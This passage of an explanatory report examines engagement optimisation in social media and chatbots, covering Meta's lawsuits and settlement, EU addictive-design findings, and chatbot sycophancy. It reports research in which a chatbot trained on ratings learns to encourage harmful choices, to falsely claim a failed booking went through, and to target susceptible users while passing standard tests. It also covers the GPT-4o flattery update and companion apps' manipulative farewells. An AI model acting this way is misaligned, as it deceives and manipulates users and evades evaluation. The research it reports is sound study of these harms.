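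However, such valuations measure what it is worth to a user to stay on a platform while everyone else stays too. Allcott and colleagues cite Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), who found that social media benefits users when they are considered individually, but that the total benefit is negative once the harm to people who are not on the platform is counted.

People can want payment to give up an app and still wish it did not exist. Suppose each student at a college would be best off without a certain app. Compared with that, using it along with all their friends leaves each student the equivalent of $10 a month worse off, and being the only one without it leaves a student $60 worse off, because they miss the jokes and invitations. Each student would therefore want $50 a month to leave alone, but would pay up to $10 a month for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective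 trap, in which each student sensibly chooses to stay even though all of them would be better off if everyone left.

Some American parents have tried to escape a similar trap by signing a pledge called Wait Until 8th, which commits them not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when most are about 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families with children in the same grade at the same school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a smartphone.

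People may use an app every day because everyone else is on it, even if they would vote to abolish it. This kind of collective trap weakens the case for treating return visits as evidence of benefit. Ordinary A/B tests miss it, as they miss other effects that users have on each other. Deactivation experiments also miss it because they measure what happens when one person leaves alone, and a whole year group of students who left together might gain more. But the trap does not require optimisation, since a popular app that never ran an experiment could create one simply because everybody was on it.

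### Whole platforms and single features

Experiments in which people deactivate Instagram can't show whether optimising for engagement changes how they feel. Participants lose their friends' photos, the ads, the recommendations and the endless feed all at once, and any of these losses could explain the change. To isolate the effect, researchers have to change one feature, keep the rest of the service the same, and measure something besides time spent.

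Allcott and colleagues draw a distinction that is useful for judging the results. They call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes people want to spend more time on the service in future. Both kinds of feature raise time spent, as moreish and interesting content both do in the two-selves model.

A company could measure this difference quite easily. Suppose autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, adds ten minutes a day for one group of users, and better recommendations add ten minutes for another. After a month, the company asks each user to decide whether to keep the new feature for the following month. If 80% keep the recommendations but only 30% keep autoplay, the recommendations were probably worth having and autoplay probably wasn't, even though both increased time spent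 by the same amount.

Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who sits on two of Meta's advisory councils, made this kind of comparison informally. *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Magid switched Facebook to a chronological feed, found it boring and went back to the ranked one. But Magid thinks that infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user scrolls, and autoplay encourage "gluttony", like a grocer who delivers more chocolate whenever supplies run low. This is one person's opinion, and Meta pays Magid's organisation for the advisory work. The example does show that someone can value a recommendation system and still object to features that remove stopping points.

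Two experiments described earlier come closer to isolating a single feature. Switching on X's ranked feed did not significantly change people's wellbeing, whereas Facebook users who received fewer notifications were more satisfied from the start. The results may differ because notifications interrupt people who are doing something else, while a ranked feed only changes what people see once they have decided to look.

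Allcott and colleagues call for more research on which features are addictive and for access to the companies' data, which would allow much larger studies. That access may be hard to get. Platformer reports that Meta sharply cut its internal research and data sharing after 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked documents about the company's products. It is legally safer for a company not to do research that it could later be blamed for ignoring.

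### What the American lawsuits have added

Much of the recent evidence about what Meta knew comes from lawsuits. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million. The next day, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in damages. In August, the New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and limited under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports these decisions.

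In the Los Angeles case, which one plaintiff brought, the jury found that the companies were careless in designing their platforms. The verdict does not measure how the same designs affect other users. A jury can be right that an app harmed one person even if the average effect is close to zero, and the large differences between participants in the 2020 experiment make that quite possible.

A bigger trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook young people and of misleading the public about the risks. Their first witness was Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director who later studied the wellbeing of teenage Instagram users as a contractor. Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) reports that Bejar accused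 Meta of putting engagement and profit before safety. He said its break-reminder tool was "designed to fail" because it was off by default and the reminders were easy to ignore.

Bejar knew Meta well, but his testimony is one critic's account of its motives. Under cross-examination, he agreed that Meta employed hundreds of people to work on safety, some of them well qualified. He also said he had not worked directly with Mark Zuckerberg during his second period there and lacked access to some of its resources. His criticism of the reminders is easier to check than his view of Zuckerberg, and it fits the evidence that limits work better when people can't dismiss them straight away.

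The jury also heard recorded testimony from Elena Davis, a Meta researcher, who read from her own internal report. She had written that Meta could give Facebook "less potential to be habit-forming" and help people break habits they didn't want. This is better evidence of what the company knew, because Davis was describing her own work for Meta. It suggests that someone at Meta thought users had unwanted habits and that a different design would reduce them. But this was a researcher's judgement, and a court would still need a test of the redesign to know how much difference it would make.

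### The settlement

The Oakland trial never reached a verdict because Meta settled on 26 August with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years, with about $12.2 billion guaranteed. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and under its terms the agreement sets no standard of care and no precedent elsewhere. The settlement is not a finding that Instagram or Facebook harmed anyone, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because six weeks of testimony would damage its business even if it won.

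The maximum payment averages about $1.7 billion a year, which Meta earned from ads in less than three days at its rate in the second quarter of 2026. The changes to the product may therefore matter more. In the participating states and territories, Meta has agreed to the following for users under 18:

| Feature | What changes |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram by default, which only a parent can relax |
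| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default |
| Notifications | Muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, with some exceptions |
| Pauses | Prompts after 15 minutes of continuous use and at 60 and 90 minutes a day |
| Likes | Counts hidden by default |
| Feed | The option of a chronological feed of accounts the user follows |
| Autoplay | The option to turn it off |

The prompts and the choice of feed are due by late December 2026, and most of the other product changes are due by late February 2027.

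The limits are stricter than those in the 2020 experiment, where adults chose their own and many could override them. Allcott and colleagues suspect that self-chosen limits would help teenagers less, because teenagers may not yet have settled views on how much social media is good for them. This supports a default that a parent controls, but it is also a reason not to assume that the adult results will carry over, since a teenager who resents a limit has a strong incentive to get round it.

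The agreement does not deal with infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). It also exempts messaging and any video of at least 22 minutes from the daily limit. Exempting messaging makes sense because it leaves teenagers who reach the limit less cut off from friends who are still online. The exemption for long videos is riskier because, as PPC Land notes, it gives Meta a reason to move teenagers towards longer formats. If Meta's teams keep testing changes for their effect on total time spent, those that promote 25-minute videos will tend to win, and total use could stay high while the company keeps to the agreement.

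An independent auditor will get data on how well the pauses work, broken down by how much teenagers use the apps. These data could help answer the question about single features. But the public will see only a summary of each report, and the changes apply to every teenager in the participating states rather than to a random half. Researchers could compare those states with Florida, which had not joined when the judge approved the settlement, but they would measure the combined effect of time limits, night blocks, hidden likes and all the other changes.

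The settlement ended the states' claims but not those of individuals and school districts, so other courts may still rule on whether the design caused harm.

### Does safety help profits?

Meta argues, as part of its defence, that it has already done a great deal. In 2024 it introduced teen accounts with protections switched on automatically. In Tennessee's separate case, the executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm told the jury that protecting children also protects the company's profits, as Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reports.

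Protecting users could well benefit a company over a long enough period. Parents who trust an app are less likely to ban it, and a company that keeps teenagers safe avoids lawsuits over harm to them. Facebook's restraint in its year-long notification test seems to have benefited the company, since use eventually recovered. If safety generally works this way, a company that wants to protect users mainly needs to run longer tests.

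Other evidence suggests that the interests of users and the company sometimes conflict. When researchers hid toxic posts, people spent less time on Facebook and more on other sites. In its announcement of the settlement, Meta (2026) urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another". If so, a company that limits teenagers' time when its competitors don't will lose some of that time to them, at least at first.

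The settlement reflects this problem. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent terms, Meta's time limit will fall to one hour per app and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If they don't, both restrictions will lapse after five years. The states also have a reason to bring the other companies in, because about $5 billion of the money depends on it. An industry-wide rule would remove the competitive disadvantage of making apps safer, much as the US rule on ticket fees removed the disadvantage of showing clear prices.

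### European action on addictive design

European regulators have gone further than the American settlement in challenging the design of the feed itself, but they have not yet reached a final decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

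On 10 July, the European Commission reached the same preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It objected that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors used the apps at night, and that users could easily dismiss its time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make its recommendations less "engagement-oriented". Meta disagrees and says the Commission hasn't taken proper account of the steps it has taken to protect teenagers.

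The Commission says these features put the brain on "autopilot", which resembles the impulsive self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. It says it examined Meta's internal data, reviewed the scientific research and interviewed experts. But its announcement doesn't estimate how much any feature adds to unwanted use, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong the causal evidence is. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis is also open to challenge and that the decision is largely strategic and symbolic. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

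In November, the Commission also accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image, because the more someone interacts with a subject, the more of it the feed shows them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. This finding is also preliminary. The harm is different from lost time, since a person could watch for only 20 minutes a day and still see little except videos about despair.

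The Commission has also proposed new laws, including the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would also replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act.

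The Digital Fairness Act would let users turn off addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). People could then decide in advance whether they want autoplay, and that choice separates an addictive feature from an engaging one. The effect would depend largely on where companies put the switch. Most large platforms and phones already offer time limits, but few people use them, partly because they are hard to find in settings menus. When researchers in the 2020 experiment showed people how to set a limit, nearly nine in ten set one.

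## Chatbots tuned on user approval and return visits

Companies that run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT record which replies people like and how often they come back, and use these records to shape what the chatbot writes. A chatbot may therefore be no safer than an endless feed, even though people open it to ask for something.

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. First, they train a large language model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. Then they train it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning). Finally, they score the model's own replies and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can reflect users' approval as well as accuracy and safety, so a user who clicks thumbs-up on a reply may be supplying training data for the next version.

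A company can test a new version of a chatbot like any other product change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes A/B tests in which the company gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they prefer, and how they use the model. A company can use such data both to train the model and to choose between finished versions, as with a ranked feed.

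A social media feed can only reorder what people have already written, so it cannot show a user praise for their business plan unless someone has posted it. A chatbot can write that praise on the spot and fit it to everything the user has said so far, and no other reader is there to object. In one respect, this makes A/B tests more informative for chatbots than for social networks, where they miss how authors adapt to a new ranking. A chatbot writes differently for the treatment group from the first day, so a test can detect the effect if the company measures the right outcome.

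### Early chatbots built to keep people talking

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe tuning a chatbot explicitly for engagement on Chai, an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. They trained a second model on past conversations to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score.

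In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%. Both results measure how much people used the chatbots, although the researchers also tracked star ratings and how often users asked for a replacement reply. Under the labelling rule, the first nine replies in a ten-reply conversation would count as engaging and the tenth would not, whether the user left because it had solved their problem or because it had bored them.

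A later paper on Chai's chatbots, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), acknowledges that retention may not perfectly match what really matters. It adds average time spent as a measure, but this is also an engagement metric and probably a worse guide than retention to what users want.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a company repeatedly training a chatbot on its users' ratings. They started with a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported giving in to it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them to give in. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the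 booking had gone through.

When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot also learned to identify them from their descriptions, give them harmful advice, and behave well with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to talk users out of travelling instead of lying to them.

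An A/B test could easily miss behaviour this selective. Suppose the susceptible 2% of users go from approving of 50% of the replies they receive to 90%, while everyone else's ratings stay the same. Average approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, which the company sees as a modest success.

The simulation shows that a chatbot trained on approval can learn to identify a small group of users who reward harmful advice, if such users exist. It can't show how many real people would reward such advice, because Williams and colleagues wrote that tendency into the simulated users. In most runs they also described the susceptible users as gullible, though the result held without this hint.

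### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case on a real service is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI reported that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

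The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weight on user approval in a chatbot's training works like changing the weights in a ranked feed. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and approval has 20%, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

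*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some staff objected when the company began tracking use in early 2023, but the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by the time engineers developed an update to ChatGPT. The engineers made many candidate versions and put those that did best on intelligence and safety into A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

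Before the release, staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought something was off, but the two accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that it set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good numbers. It released HH because of the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

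Users complained at once. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. That version, from March, was also sycophantic to some degree. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

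It is unclear why people in the test liked a model that the public ridiculed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much reliance on short-term feedback, which suggests that users enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later, but the complaints came within hours. Alternatively, the loudest critics may have been unusual and the average user content. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that use fell.

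The episode also weakens the two-selves model's case for return visits, because flattery can mislead the reflective self too. Bing's users could tell that a search had failed, but someone who mistakes bad advice for excellent advice will choose to return.

OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with deception, invented facts or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first statement, it had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

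It is harder to establish how much harm the flattery did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and some of these people might have become ill anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That may be because heavy use does harm, or because people already struggling use it more.

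### What flattering advice does to people

Experiments can separate the effects of flattery from the problems people bring to a chatbot, which case reports can't do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

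The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows the difference that the sycophantic version made in the first and third experiments:

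| Participants' ratings | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of asking it similar questions again | +13% | +13% |

A company that judged these two chatbots by approval or intended return visits would release the sycophantic one. It would not see the results in the first two rows unless it asked about them. The flattery also affected the letters people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the flattering one.

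The main weakness is that the live conversations compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one rather than a neutral one. The instructions, published in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), required one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results therefore combine the effect of flattery with the effect of being told off, and people might like a balanced adviser as much as a flattering one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

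In the real disputes, nobody knows who was right, so the critical chatbot may have misled some participants who had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement because they came with an outside verdict, though it came from Reddit users. The experiments also measured only whether people intended to return. The test of HH recorded actual visits, so it is stronger evidence of whether people come back.

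Knowing about flattery may not protect people from it. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in a summary by Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or objective. In another of the experiments, people who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a human had, but its flattery swayed them just as much.

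### When users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character, have a stronger reason than most chatbots to prolong a conversation. Many earn money from ads, subscriptions or in-app purchases. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when a user tries to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app, which gives the app a last chance to respond.

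The researchers had a language model play the user in short conversations on six popular apps, and sent 200 goodbyes on each. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and some described the character physically stopping the user from leaving. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots can be built without this behaviour.

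The audit does not show where the replies came from. Under the simplest labelling rule in Chai's early research, a plain farewell would usually score 0 and a teasing one 1, so training for engagement could easily produce such replies. But a model might also learn clingy dialogue from fiction, and Chai had the lowest rate of such replies among the five commercial apps.

To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the neutral reply:

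| Reply to the goodbye | Further time in the chat (seconds) | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98* | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63* | 74* |
| Demanding an answer | 55* | 60* |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43* | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the chatbot | 42* | 70* |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer, but not because they enjoyed it. The hint made them curious, while several of the other replies made them angry enough to write back. An engagement metric counts an angry reply such as "Are you threatening me?" as a further message. Of 250 people who wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

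The hint kept people longest and had no detectable penalty. A company that tested all six replies, using intention to leave as a guardrail metric, would therefore reject the crudest and keep the hint. Mild dark patterns similarly provoked no backlash in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment.

The stakes in this experiment were low. The hint took up less than a minute and a half of people's time, and the ratings came from people who had read one exchange on an app they didn't use. Someone who hears every evening that there is one more thing to say may learn to ignore the hint or tire of the app. But a lonely person who has talked to the same character for a year may find it much harder to leave than a paid participant does after 15 minutes.

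### How much of the flattery comes from approval

Many researchers blame sycophancy on the stage of training that rewards replies people prefer. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve users' wellbeing, calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. Two other papers from 2026 suggest this is only part of the explanation.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after the later stage of preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of how far models protect a user's self-image, most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, when scores rose from 41–53%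 to 75–84%.

A chatbot can therefore be sycophantic without any tuning on approval. But these were small models, and their preference training did not use ratings from a live product. The results don't contradict OpenAI's explanation that a new signal from users' ratings made an existing tendency worse. Yang and colleagues also point out that developers choose the fine-tuning data, so a company can't simply blame its users' taste for flattery.

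People's preference for agreeable replies may be weaker than is often assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but the gap was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and in many cases agreement was warranted because the user was right.

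The results were less reassuring when users made moral or personal claims that were wrong. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages, voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points. In Community Alignment, a collection of judgements by annotators in five countries, the annotators favoured the less agreeable reply by 2 points. People can evidently reward honesty, but they may be less willing to when the mistake is their own. If so, thumbs-up ratings are particularly risky training data, because they come from the people the chatbot might flatter.

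Some sycophancy arises after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally increased it. A company that adds memory because people find it useful may also make its chatbot more flattering.

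### Whether a franker chatbot loses users

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, experts agree that GPT-5 is safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

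This suggests that managers thought the safer model was reducing use, but it doesn't measure the model's effect. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and competitors were improving at the same time. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, for February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Such a widespread move to newer models would be surprising if most users needed flattery. But the experiments with search engines showed that people tend to accept defaults, so the move doesn't prove that users preferred the newer models. The remaining 0.1%, perhaps 100,000 people, protested strongly. They would barely change an average over all users, although they may include some of the people whom a flattering chatbot affects most.

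Flattery may also drive users away in the long run. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes people who noticed the flattery, stopped confiding in the chatbot and kept using it only for practical tasks. Many of them suspected that the company had designed the chatbot to flatter them so that they would keep using it. People who write about sycophancy online are not typical users, so these comments don't show how common the reaction is. But Google's users learned to ignore bad ads in a similar way, and a short A/B test would miss this reaction for the same reason.

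OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is the revealed preference argument, and the company's experience with HH is a good reason to doubt it. OpenAI has also added break reminders during long sessions and lets customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

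A company could in principle keep the warmth that people missed in GPT-5 without the unearned agreement. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. A warm, informal style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply took their side did. Warmth and agreement may still be hard to separate in practice. Earlier work by Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

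## What separates harmful testing programmes from benign ones

OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o after users in an A/B test preferred it. Facebook kept a test of fewer notifications running for a year, long enough for the lost visits to return. Both were randomised experiments, but their effects on users depended on what people chose to measure, for how long and on whom, and on who could stop a release.

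### Adding other signals to the ranking

A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks and comments can add other predictions to the same formula. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop at which academics and staff from seven large platforms shared what they knew. Participants discussed three kinds of signal most: quality scores, surveys about individual items, and controls that users set.

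A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. Paid raters, a classifier or a fixed rule might score posts for spam, clickbait or how informative they are. Many participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to have low quality scores, especially posts about politics or health. However, an internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments that engaged people across the political spectrum were of much higher quality than comments that engaged only one side.

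Surveys take more work because a company has to ask a random sample of users about something they have just seen, such as whether a video was worth their time. It then trains a model to predict how any user would answer about any video, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Suppose someone would probably watch video A for three minutes and video B for two, but has a 20% chance of rating A highly and a 60% chance for B. A comes first if the company ranks by minutes alone. If it multiplies the chance of a high rating by 4 and adds the result to the minutes, A scores 3.8 and B scores 4.4, so B comes first.

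Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained only about 4% of the variation. Several platforms had also tried different questions until they found one whose answers matched their existing quality scores. Answers to a question chosen this way are weak evidence of what users wanted. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can use an innocuous question chosen this way to justify a controversial decision to demote some content.

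### From clicks to watch time to surveys at YouTube

YouTube has changed the main signals behind its recommendations twice. It relied on clicks early on, which rewarded misleading titles. *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) gives the example of a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like Wimbledon highlights and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. It kept the change and later reported that more people came back in the long run.

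Watch time is still an engagement metric, and people sometimes watch for hours and regret it. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". If someone watches a 30-minute video and a ten-minute video, and gives them three and five stars respectively, watch time is 40 minutes but valued watchtime is ten. A model predicts ratings for viewers who weren't asked, and YouTube checks its predictions against real ratings kept out of the training data.

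YouTube kept using older signals after it introduced surveys. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, likes and shares. By 2019 it was also tracking total time on the site alongside a new measure of "quality watch time". The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement before people's wellbeing. YouTube's account can't settle this because it doesn't show whether viewers became better off. The 20% drop in views does show that a company will sometimes accept a large loss on an old metric once it believes in a new one.

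Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure. YouTube notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so for news and scientific topics it lets the judgements of trained raters override the satisfaction signals.

### When a survey becomes another engagement metric

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer system for short videos. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, then trains a model on their answers. When Facebook's older rules labelled a video a good match, viewers agreed 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the new model. In a test on more than ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

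So surveys and engagement need not conflict. But Meta trained the model on the same question it used to judge the results, and a video can match someone's interests without doing them any good, such as a betting video shown to a gambler. The rise in engagement is unusually large for a single change, and Meta doesn't define its engagement measure, so Twyman's law applies here too.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), by another Meta team, compared three survey questions, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, one whether it matched their interests, and one how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Without any survey answers, the team's model correctly predicted whether someone would come back the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%.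 Neither of the other answers helped significantly.

The team used the question about returning to adjust a video ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Users probably gained a little from this. But a company that keeps whichever question best predicts return visits has made another engagement metric, with a survey as its source. If people often return to videos they don't consider worth their time, an honest question about worth will predict returns badly, and that is a reason to ask it. (The answers might also fail to predict returns because one rating of one video says little about anyone's plans for tomorrow.)

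### Letting users set the ranking

Controls such as "see less like this" let people correct a feed directly, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use them. The default setting matters far more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default.

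The few people who use feed controls can still improve the feed for others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook built a model in 2022 that predicted dislikes, partly from clicks on the small cross in the corner of each post. Using the model in ranking raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3% and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. Some people abuse these signals, such as by reporting posts they want to suppress, so some platforms limit how much the signals affect ranking.

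In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tested a more ambitious control that lets people choose the values they want to see in their feed. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and users gave each value a weight from −1 to 1. If a user weighted caring at 1 and power at −0.5, a post rated 5 for caring and 2 for power would score 5 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 4.

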